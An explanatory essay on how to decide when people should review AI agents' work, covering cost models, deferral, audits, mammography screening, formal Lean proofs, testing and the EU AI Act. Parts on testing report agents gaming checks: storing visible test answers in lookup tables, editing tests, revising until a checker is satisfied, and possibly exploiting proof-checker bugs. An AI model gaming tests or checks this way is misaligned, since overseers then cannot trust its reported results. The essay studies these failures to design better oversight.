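A group may also reasonably insist on a review that loses time on average if one mistake could end a project or injure a patient. Saving ten minutes on each of a thousand requests does not help a group that has just lost its study's data.

### Estimating the terms from past work

The reviewer's time is the easiest term to measure, as long as the group counts the hours she spends reading, not the days a file sits in her inbox. The loss from waiting, *w*, depends on what work the delay holds up. If the agent has other work and nobody needs the result yet, *w* is close to zero. If five people can't start until she approves, *w* includes the hours they lose.

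The group can estimate *L* by adding up the time people spent repairing everything that depended on past errors that surfaced late. This estimate will usually be too low because it leaves out errors nobody has found. The group can estimate *d* by planting errors, and an independent check of past overrides helps estimate *f* and *M*.

The error rate is the hardest term, because ordinary review records contain only the errors that reviewers noticed. Fortunately, the group doesn't need to know it exactly. Rearranging the rule gives the error rate at which a review starts to pay:

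*e* > (*c* + *w* + *f*·*M*) / (*d*·*L* + *f*·*M*)

Reviewing the experiment designs is justified only if at least about 9% of them are unsound. If a thorough check of 100 randomly chosen designs finds 15 unsound ones, the true rate is probably between 9% and 24%, which is just enough to justify the reviews. If it finds five, the true rate could be from 2% to 11%, and the group needs a larger sample. The group doesn't need such a precise estimate for the code edits, because reviewing them would lose time even if the error rate were several times higher.

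### What makes an error expensive

An error is more serious when nobody can undo it, when later work builds on it, or when it harms people outside the project. Li and colleagues point out that a chemistry agent's wrong decision can start as a line of text and lead to an invalid calculation, then to an expensive simulation or a physical experiment. The mistake becomes much more expensive to correct at each stage, so review is most useful just before the work moves to the next one.

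NORA (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an agent for research with geographic data, places review gates in roughly this way. It stops for a person to choose the research idea, authorise access to sensitive data or very large downloads, and approve any synthetic data before using them. It stops again before writing up its findings as a paper and before submitting it. It runs the analysis and up to four rounds of automated criticism without routinely stopping, but calls a person if it gets stuck.

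The gate for synthetic data is a good example of a high *L*. If the hospital's agent filled gaps in the records with invented patients, every later table would include them without looking unusual. But NORA doesn't show that these are the best places to stop. Six specialists and three language models rated the quality of its research, and those ratings are weak evidence of any one gate's value.

Harm to others is the part of *L* that organisations are most likely to leave out. If the hospital cancels its follow-up calls because of a faulty analysis, *L* has to include the harm to patients as well as the group's hours.

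### Why more review can catch less

The rule treats *d* as fixed, but every review draws on the same person's attention. Suppose the statistician reviews five experiment designs a week and catches 60% of the unsound ones. With the figures above, she prevents a loss of 18 hours. Her manager then asks her to review 20 routine code edits as well, and the extra reading lowers her catch rate to 45% on everything. She now prevents a loss of 13.5 hours on the designs and 0.9 on the edits, or 14.4 hours. She does five times as many reviews but saves fewer hours, even before counting the extra time she spends reviewing.

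The size of that drop is invented, but Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. In this example, a much smaller drop, from 60% to 55%, would cancel out the benefit of the extra reviews.

A group can therefore go wrong by judging each step separately. Each of twenty reviews may look worthwhile if the group assumes a rested reviewer's catch rate, but doing all twenty may tire the reviewer and make her worse at the five that matter most. It is safer to rank the possible reviews by the loss they prevent per hour of reading, start at the top, and measure *d* again after adding more.

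### Sending only the doubtful cases

The same kind of step can be safe in one case and risky in another, so a group may want the AI to pick out the cases it is unsure about. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in papers of 1957 and 1970 on machines that read printed characters. Such a machine could reject a character it found doubtful and leave it to a person. If the person is always right, then *d* is 1, *f* is 0, and the review rule reduces to:

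reject when *e* > (*c* + *w*) / *L*

Here *e* is the probability of error in the individual case. If a review takes half an hour and an error wastes ten hours, the machine should send every case in which *e* is above 5% to a human reviewer.

Chow's reject option doesn't account for cases that are hard for the person too, such as a character too smudged for either the machine or the person to read. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed methods for learning to defer, in which a system uses past cases to learn where the person tends to be right and where its own answers tend to be wrong. If the AI is right in 60% of cases of a certain kind and the reviewer in 55%, the AI keeps those cases even though it is unsure. These methods require a record of the person's decisions on many past cases, which a research group working on new questions may not have.

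AutoResearchClaw, which Liu and colleagues tested with seven schedules of human input, can adjust its stopping points to the person using it. It estimates its uncertainty at each stage and pauses when the estimate passes a threshold. It pauses more often at stages where the researcher has often overridden it, and continues without her at stages she has nearly always approved.

This saves time if her approvals were careful. If she approved stages without reading them, the system would learn to stop asking, and she would lose the chance to object. Frequent overrides can also mislead it, because she may be replacing good work with her own worse ideas. Liu and colleagues tested parts of the system by removing them one at a time, but they did not remove the adaptive pauses, so it is unclear how much the pauses help.

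An agent can also be unsure of what the person wants. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes a biology research system that decides after each cycle of work whether to continue or ask. It pauses when findings contradict each other, the research question is ambiguous, the next steps lead in incompatible directions, or the same evidence supports competing conclusions. It also asks before starting a complex analysis that the user didn't request, and stops when more work would add little.

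At most of these pauses, the user supplies something she knows or has to decide, such as which of two directions matters more to her, so her answer is useful even if she couldn't find an error in the code. But Weidener and colleagues tested only the part of the system that analyses data, so they did not measure whether the system pauses at the right times.

### Errors that raise no alarm

All these methods depend on the AI detecting a reason for doubt, and the double counting at the hospital would give it none. The merge ran, the findings don't conflict, and the question is clear, so the agent would report the wrong result with full confidence.

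In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) measured how often such errors get through. One AI model answered questions about companies' financial reports, and a stronger model scored each answer from 0 to 1 and suggested corrections. With up to ten attempts per question, accuracy rose from 54% to 89%. Cho and Sun wanted no more than 5% of the answers released without human review to be wrong, so they could not release every answer unreviewed.

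They first tried releasing an answer once the scores had stayed high for three or five attempts in a row. With a minimum score of 0.90 or 0.95, this released 77% to 87% of the answers, and 5.7% to 8.2% of those were wrong. Chance could explain why the 5.7% rate is above 5%, but not why the 8.2% rate is. Requiring three perfect scores in a row eliminated the errors but released only 1.3% of the answers.

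Revising an answer until it passes can make a high score less trustworthy. On a set of harder questions, 13% of the answers that scored at least 0.90 at the first attempt were wrong, compared with 25% of those that reached 0.90 only after revision. Questions whose answers need revision are probably harder to begin with. But a model that keeps revising in response to a checker may also learn to satisfy the checker without fixing the mistake.

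Cho and Sun's own method uses human verdicts on a sample of answers that passed the automatic check to choose how high a score to require and how many attempts to allow. It approves a release rule only if the verdicts show, with 90% confidence, that fewer than 5% of the released answers are wrong. After 1,000 human checks, there was usually too little evidence to approve any rule, and on average only 2.5% of answers were released without review. After 5,000 checks, 24% were released without review, and about 1.2% of those were wrong.

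If each check takes as long as a later review, the organisation has to process about 20,700 more questions before the 5,000 checks have saved as much time as they took. The checks add less work if people would have reviewed those answers anyway. A bank with a constant stream of similar questions might find the checking worthwhile, but the hospital group, with ten analyses a day, would need more than five years to recover the time.

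The number of checks depends mainly on how close the AI's error rate is to the limit. Cho and Sun prove that it has to grow in proportion to:

(log(1/*δ*) + log(1/*η*)) / *Δ*²

*Δ* is the gap between the AI's true error rate and the highest acceptable one. *δ* is the accepted chance of approving a rule that is too inaccurate, and *η* is the accepted chance of failing to automate as much as the organisation wants. Halving the gap quadruples the number of checks. In a simulation, 600 checks were enough for a gap of 5 percentage points, but a gap of 1 point required 16,300.

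Running the AI more often can't replace these checks. An AI could give the same answers and receive the same automatic scores in two workplaces, yet be wrong 3% of the time in one and 8% in the other. Only someone who can recognise the right answers could tell the two workplaces apart.

Cho and Sun took their correct answers from a corrected version of a public question set, so the experiment doesn't include the mistakes that real experts would make. Their guarantee also assumes that the models and the kind of question stay the same. An organisation that switches to a new model every few months would have to start again each time.

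*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) gives another reason to test a routing rule before relying on it. It considers parties whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning that cases they put at 70% are true 70% of the time. It proves that any fixed rule for combining their predictions either follows the same party essentially every time or sometimes does worse than the least accurate of them. High confidence alone doesn't make it safe to let one party decide. The theorem covers every possible situation, but an organisation's rule only has to work in its own.

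### Random audits

An organisation that reviews only the cases its AI flags learns nothing about the others. If the agent flags ten of the hospital's 100 analyses and the statistician finds three errors among them, she still doesn't know whether the other 90 contain no errors or twenty. She can estimate the number by checking a random sample of the 90. Checking only those that look odd would miss the errors she most needs to count, which are in analyses that look normal.

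If a reviewer checks 60 unflagged analyses and finds no errors, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such analyses are wrong. To show that the rate is below 1%, she would need to check about 300 and again find no errors. She also has to allow for the errors she misses. If a test with planted errors shows that she catches half of them, finding two errors in 100 analyses suggests a true rate of about 4%.

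Audits need to continue after a long run without errors, because the agent or the kind of work may change. A few random pauses would also correct the weakness in AutoResearchClaw's thresholds, since the researcher would still occasionally review stages they had always approved. At half an hour each, auditing 2% of 1,000 analyses takes only ten hours, compared with 500 hours for all of them.

### Fewer readings, more cancers found

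The MASAI trial tested routing in Sweden's breast cancer screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. It randomly divided 105,934 women into two groups, and an AI system scored the mammograms in one group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

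Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and that screening detected 29% more cancers. If standard screening takes exactly two readings per woman, a 44% reduction leaves an average of 1.12, so only about one woman in eight had a second reader.

Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, so the trial also had to measure how many dangerous ones screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group. Doctors diagnose these cancers between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. But the trial aimed to show that AI support was no worse than two readers, and AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes the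 numbers in the two groups as comparable, despite its headline. The safer conclusion is that radiologists did much less reading without missing more cancers.

Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, serve the same purpose as a random audit because they reveal errors among women whose mammograms were judged normal. Few other kinds of AI-assisted work have such a reliable way to discover these errors later.

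The trial supports replacing two readers with one for most women, but it didn't test having no reader. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial can't separate the benefit of routing from the benefit of those marks.

### Which cases should a person decide?

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether a single curve could show which cases to automate and which to give to people. They asked 1,501 people in the United States to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true. For each statement, participants saw GPT-4o's calibrated probability that it was true, and they could search the web.

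The curve, *V*(*x*), is the share of statements that people classify correctly when the AI puts the probability at *x*. On its own, the AI would be right with a probability of *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. A person should therefore decide the case when:

*V*(*x*) > max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

People did better than the AI when it put the probability between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range, even though they could see its answer. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it said 81%, they were right about 79% of the time, but would have been right 81% of the time if they had always agreed with the AI.

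Economists call *V*(*x*) a sufficient statistic because it contains everything about people's behaviour that affects the choice, so the designer doesn't have to know whether people err through overconfidence, laziness or distrust. The method assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people see, and it could fail if they work differently when they see only hard cases.

To check this, Agarwal and colleagues used the curve to predict how well five arrangements would work, then tried them with new participants. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. Four of the arrangements, compared with the AI deciding everything, did as follows:

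| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, after seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases produced nearly all of the gain. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases left to them added only 0.2 points, which could be chance.

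One problem with having people decide everything was that participants tried less hard when the AI seemed sure. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this loss of effort made only a small difference to accuracy. Overconfidence mattered more, as 29% of the statements participants called definitely false were true.

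If nobody reviews the cases where the AI is confident, nobody catches the errors among them. Of the statements that a calibrated AI rates 95% likely to be true, one in 20 is false. But the designer knows how many errors to expect, because calibrating the AI required a large set of statements with known answers.

Human review adds less as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which was right 86.4% of the time on its own. The best arrangement would send 13.9% of the statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. It would beat full automation by only 0.4 points, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o. Letting people decide every case with Sol's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%.

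Participants took about 47 seconds per statement. At that rate, people following the review rule would spend about 15 minutes for each additional statement classified correctly with GPT-4o, and about 27 minutes with Sol. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong label does. The time may be justified for a false claim about a medicine but too long for a trivia site.

The figures for Sol are predictions based on how people responded to GPT-4o, and the participants were not professional fact-checkers. In a sample of 20 of Sol's apparent errors, the researchers traced 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the data.

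*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. If people forget that their information overlaps with the AI's, as the radiologists did, the AI does better alone once it is capable enough. The more the information overlaps, the less capable the AI has to be for this to happen. If people combined the information correctly, they would always add something.

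### Extracting data for a meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so someone first has to extract details from each one, such as the number of patients and the size of the effect. Jansen and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models on this task, with thousands of studies and hundreds of variables. Together, the models took less than an hour to do work that would have taken a person an estimated 6,500 hours or more. *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, a 2026 commentary by Macnamara, reports that their accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the variable.

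Because errors are spread so unevenly, checking everything and checking nothing are both wasteful. Macnamara cites a related test in which ChatGPT judged the quality of clinical trials. It was right 96.7% of the time about whether clinicians knew which treatment each patient was getting, but only 56.7% about whether the trial had assigned patients properly at random.

Suppose checking one entry takes five minutes, the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, and a missed error wastes an hour. Ignoring cases where the reviewer overrides a correct answer, a check saves an average of about 21 minutes on the question about random assignment and less than two minutes on the question about clinicians. Checking saves time only where the error rate is above about 10%. The group could review every answer about random assignment and audit a random sample of the others. Newer models will have different error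 rates, so the group would have to measure them again.

The harm an error does also differs between variables. A wrong publication year may change nothing, while a reversed sign on an effect can turn evidence for a treatment into evidence against it. A group might therefore check every effect size even if the AI rarely gets one wrong.

Checking can take longer than five minutes. In the test of trial quality, ChatGPT and a second model, Claude, made 57% of their errors by misjudging evidence they had correctly identified. A reviewer could correct those by reading the passage. In the other 43%, the model had misidentified or missed the evidence, so the reviewer would have to search the article herself. Macnamara cites a study in which full extraction took researchers from less than one hour to more than six and a half hours per article. The missing detail may also be in a supplement or an earlier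 version of the study that the AI never received.

Jansen and colleagues suggest a form of selective review in which a second person steps in only when the first person disagrees with most of the models. Macnamara objects that nobody has tested this, and that the first person may keep adjusting the instructions until the models agree with her. A second person who sees only occasional disputes would also know the literature less well, and might not recognise a study's peculiarities.

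As an example of the first objection, suppose the first person makes 50 errors in 1,000 entries and the models make the same mistake in 25 of them. Those 25 errors produce no disagreement, so the second person never sees them. Giving the second person a random sample of the entries on which everyone agrees would show how common such errors are, and would also give that person more experience of the literature.

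Macnamara argues that rigour must come before efficiency in a meta-analysis. Under the rule, this holds for the data that determine the conclusion, because *L* is large. But time is limited, and Macnamara also notes that meta-analyses in psychology often neglect to assess the quality of the studies they include, partly because doing so takes so long. A team that stops rechecking details the AI reliably gets right could spend that time deciding which studies to trust.

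## What can check the work when people cannot read it all?

Selective review reduces how much people have to read, but some AI output is too long for anyone to read even once. Other checks can then replace a full reading. From most to least conclusive, they are formal proof, tests that run the work, replication, review by a second AI, and summaries written for people.

### A proof of 17 million lines

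On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero), which determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. By his own account, Alpöge steered Claude towards an approach that had worked in a simpler setting, but near the end Claude went far beyond him, using some mathematics that he had little command of. He released the complete proof before he had mastered it.

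Even the person who guided the proof couldn't vouch for it by reading it. He published it only in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, as 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files. At ten seconds a line, reading it once would take about 47,000 hours, or more than 23 years of full-time work.

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. It accepts a step only if the rules allow it, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

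Until recently, few people could put in the work that such certainty requires. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took around 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines. Hales reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had 13 million lines and took 11 days to generate.

Checking the Riemann proof was also quick. The day after the proof's release, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of existing mathematics, certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the full proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80.

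*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. The check compiled every file, replayed each one through Lean's kernel, ran a second kernel, and searched the code for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. It found no errors. Rubinstein then checked a version of about 76,000 lines that other Anthropic staff and Claude had posted on November 25, and six kernels accepted it.

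### The part that someone still has to read

A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The post's code formalizes the theorem as the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. This claim is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, yet it looks right and Lean compiles it.

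Lean would at least reject any proof of that version. A mistake that weakened the theorem would be harder to notice. If the code had covered only *n* = 3, for example, a valid proof would exist, but it would prove much less.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the part that people have to read is short. In ordinary notation, the formal statement is:

for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6, …, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is ½

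*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* points out that two of the proof's files contain the whole claim, and the other 175,185 support it. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's files prove exactly that statement.

Other statements are much longer. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post reports that its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have broken the proof.

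Sometimes a formal proof establishes something other than the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who took "checked in Lean" to mean that the main theorem had been checked would be wrong about roughly one in eight of these papers.

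Formal proof is less useful for work that depends on facts about the world. A proof could guarantee that the hospital agent's code counts each patient once, but not that the hospital recorded transfers the same way before and after 2023.

### When the proof checker is wrong

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. It was false, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traces this to two unrelated bugs. The kernel did not check one expression in the proof, and the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted that same expression.

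Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. He writes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case where one caught an error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a specialised AI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This shows that a second checker can catch what the first one misses, but researchers had gone looking for those mistakes, so Paulson may still be right about proofs that people publish in earnest.

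Lean has since gained a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under close human supervision. As de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), con-leche could still fail if the software that turns its code into a running program had a bug. The developers therefore made a second version, con-ron, in another programming language, where the same bug is very unlikely to exist.

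Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that for the Riemann proof to be wrong, every one of these checkers would need an unnoticed bug at the same time. Some people have worried that an AI might look for such bugs because exploiting one is easier than proving the theorem. Breitner (2026), who created one of the checkers, reports in *Riemann con leche* not yet having seen an agent try this without being asked to.

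### Tests cover only what someone specified

Most work has no theorem to prove, so people test it instead. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer, so it shows only whether the program works on that input. The faulty version of Fermat's theorem would pass tests on a million sets of positive whole numbers. Only a test with a zero would expose the fault, and a person who had thought of zero would have written the statement correctly. Similarly, an automatic test finds the hospital's double counting only because someone realised that a merge can duplicate patients.

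An agent can also pass the tests without doing the task. *SpecBench* (2026) measured this by giving coding agents a specification and a set of tests for individual features, then running tests the agents had never seen. Every model could pass all the visible tests on every task, but they did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew as the tasks became more complex. Some agents built features that worked separately but didn't share data. Others stored the visible tests' inputs and expected answers in a lookup table, so the program could return each answer without computing it.

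If the tests for a readmissions program use 20 invented patients, a program that only looks up 20 stored answers would score 100% and then fail on the first real patient. Its test report would look the same as that of a program that works.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists other shortcuts, including changing the tests or their expected answers. An organisation can prevent some of this by keeping some tests where the agent cannot read or edit them. Hidden tests become less informative if the agent sees its score after every attempt, because it can then adjust its code to pass them without reading them.

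### Running the work again

Replication is a weaker check than a good test because it compares a result with an earlier result instead of with a known right answer. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann code and got the same exported proof file. That ruled out a faulty computer or an altered copy. A mistake in the code would have been in every copy, and it was ruled out by the kernels, not by the replication.

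If the statistician reran the hospital agent's code on the same records, she would get the same table with the same patients counted twice. The agent that found eight cross-validation methods to have exactly zero bias would probably have got the same result if it had repeated its analysis. Replication is a stronger check when a second person or agent starts from the raw records and writes a new analysis without seeing the first. Even then, both could overlook the change in how the data were recorded.

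Replication can also depend on help from the organisation that produced the work. The Xena post describes a request from Anthropic to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem. The writer's computer ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claims about the work until the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Sutherland made the Riemann proof easier to recheck by publishing the exported file, which takes about 100 gigabytes of memory to check and needs no compiling.

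### AI reviewers of AI-written code

In software, AI often reviews the code. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*, reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and stands to gain if review is seen as a bottleneck.

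So far, AI review seems mostly to add to human reading rather than replace it. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Much of that reading is shallow, though. About 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

The best evidence on what AI reviewers catch comes from code with known defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested them on 584 such cases, and the best systems found about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the defects, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by its comments would think well of it, because the comments don't show which defects it missed.

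The one-third figure could be wrong in either direction. Except for the Google product, the systems couldn't run code or use tools, which ordinary coding agents can do. On the other hand, a Claude model had first removed defects that it judged impossible to detect from the material given, and people might have caught some of those. The result is a good reason not to let such a reviewer approve changes alone, but it doesn't show that a hurried person would find more.

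The earlier *CR-Bench* (2026) found that AI reviewers caught severe defects more often than minor ones, which makes the overall rate less alarming. They struggled when a defect depended on something outside the change, such as how another part of the system behaves. An experienced colleague might know this, but in the LeadDev survey only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far a change's effects will reach.

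### Two checkers with the same blind spot

Adding a second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. The share that gets past both is:

missed by both = 0.2² + *ρ* × 0.2 × 0.8

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two checkers' misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checkers miss exactly the same errors. Out of 1,000 errors, 40 get past both checkers when *ρ* is 0, 120 when it is 0.5, and 200 when it is 1. When *ρ* is 1, the second checker catches nothing that the first one missed, even though it catches just as many errors on its own.

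Two reviewers that each catch only a third of defects would together miss 44% of them, even if their errors were completely independent.

Language models do share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The models were answering questions rather than reviewing work, so the study doesn't give a value of *ρ* for code reviewers, but it does make 4% an optimistic guess. An agent that reviews its own code is likely to be even worse at catching errors that come from misreading the request. If it misread the request and counted planned second operations as readmissions, it will probably misread the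 request again when it reviews the table.

Using independent checkers also offers less protection against an agent that keeps trying. If each faulty version of a program has a 4% chance of passing both checkers, an agent that submits 50 different faulty versions has an 87% chance of getting at least one through. The false Collatz proof is an extreme case, because it passed two checkers with unrelated bugs. An organisation should therefore record how many attempts came before a pass. It should also plant errors and count those that both checkers miss, to measure directly how much their failures overlap.

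### Summaries written for people

A summary is the weakest check, because the agent that did the work usually writes it. If the agent believes that a merge succeeded, it will report success in the summary even if the merge failed.

Even careful summaries can leave most of the argument unproved. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Alpöge warned that parts of the timeline he released with the proof paraphrase an AI summary of mathematics outside his expertise and might make no sense.

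Rubinstein's guide is still useful because it identifies which steps it takes from the Lean code and lists what remains to be written, so a reader can see where to look next. The hospital's agent could similarly report the number of patients before and after each merge, which would let the statistician spot 600 extra patients in a few seconds.

### Choosing the checks and reading their failures

People still have to decide what to check. In the Riemann case, they chose the statement to compare, looked for hidden assumptions and decided how many independent kernels were enough. At the hospital, someone has to think to compare the number of patients with the admissions register.

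They also have to interpret the failures. Several of Sutherland's first results might have alarmed a newcomer. Two of the checkers supplied with Lean rejected the proof because those versions didn't support a construction it used, and a third, lean4lean, couldn't read the older library the proof relied on. A copy of lean4lean built for the older version of Lean could read it, but hit its step limit on five of the 175,187 files, then accepted them when the limit was raised. All of these failures came from limitations of the checkers, not faults in the proof, but someone had to investigate to find that out. A person in a hurry might have rejected a correct proof or, after a few such false alarms, ignored a real error.

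Work that passes every check still needs a random audit, but few organisations count the errors that get through. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach users, and 24% said they track no measures of code review. If the statistician's audit found a wrong analysis, she could add a test for that mistake and run it on all the earlier analyses.

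## When should a person stay involved even if results do not improve?

Even if the hospital's agent became so accurate that the statistician's review no longer improved its analyses, the hospital might still want a person involved. Someone has to answer to the patients, a rare failure could be disastrous, and the staff must be able to stop the agent and may lose skills they still need. High average accuracy doesn't resolve any of these concerns, but not all of them justify making the agent wait for approval.

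### Someone who can explain and reverse a decision

When a bank refuses someone a loan, they may want to know why, to object, and to have a person reverse the decision if it was wrong. Their claim to these things is just as strong even if the bank's system is right about 99% of other applicants.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known attempt to guarantee this kind of human oversight. It covers uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. The hospital's study of phone calls would probably not count as high-risk.

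The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system or decide not to use it. This gives people the power to step in, but it generally doesn't require them to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras to a list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, border control and asylum.

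These duties don't bind anyone yet. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. That law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for those in Annex I, which covers regulated products such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

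Article 14 mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a law. But it only requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency, and warnings alone did little in the experiments on automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) also points out that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between a system's supplier and the organisation that uses it. The supplier can warn about over-reliance, but the organisation decides how many cases each person reviews in an hour.

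In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) objects to such rules more broadly. He examined 41 policies and concluded that they depend on people to correct algorithms' mistakes, which people mostly can't do. He also argues that the policies make flawed tools look legitimate without fixing them. Suppose a system for detecting benefit fraud wrongly accuses many poor families, and the agency adds an official who accepts nearly every accusation. The families are hardly better off, but the agency can now say that a person makes the decision. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

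A defender of Article 14 could reply that it isn't meant to fix a bad tool by itself, because it is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, on matters such as data quality and accuracy, have been applied. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, but it doesn't set a minimum, such as the share of planted errors an overseer should catch. An organisation might therefore try to comply by appointing a reviewer who catches almost none. Green's demand for evidence would help to prevent this.

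In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system, such as its overseer, takes the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over it, and that this protects the system and its makers. She takes the term from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault for looking at her phone, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little about drivers' complacency, which psychologists had been describing for decades.

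The hospital would create the same problem if it made the statistician responsible for ten analyses a day when she has time to read three. Removing her wouldn't help, because then perhaps nobody would answer for the results. It would be fairer to match blame to control, so she could answer for the three analyses she reads, and the manager who set her workload could answer for the other seven.

The right to an explanation doesn't always require a person to act before a decision takes effect. If a bank can reverse a refusal, a prompt appeal may protect the applicant just as well as a review beforehand, provided that whoever hears the appeal has time to examine the case from the start. Nobody can undo an arrest based on a false face match, so it is easier to justify making the police wait for two people to confirm the match.

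### Failures that a good average can hide

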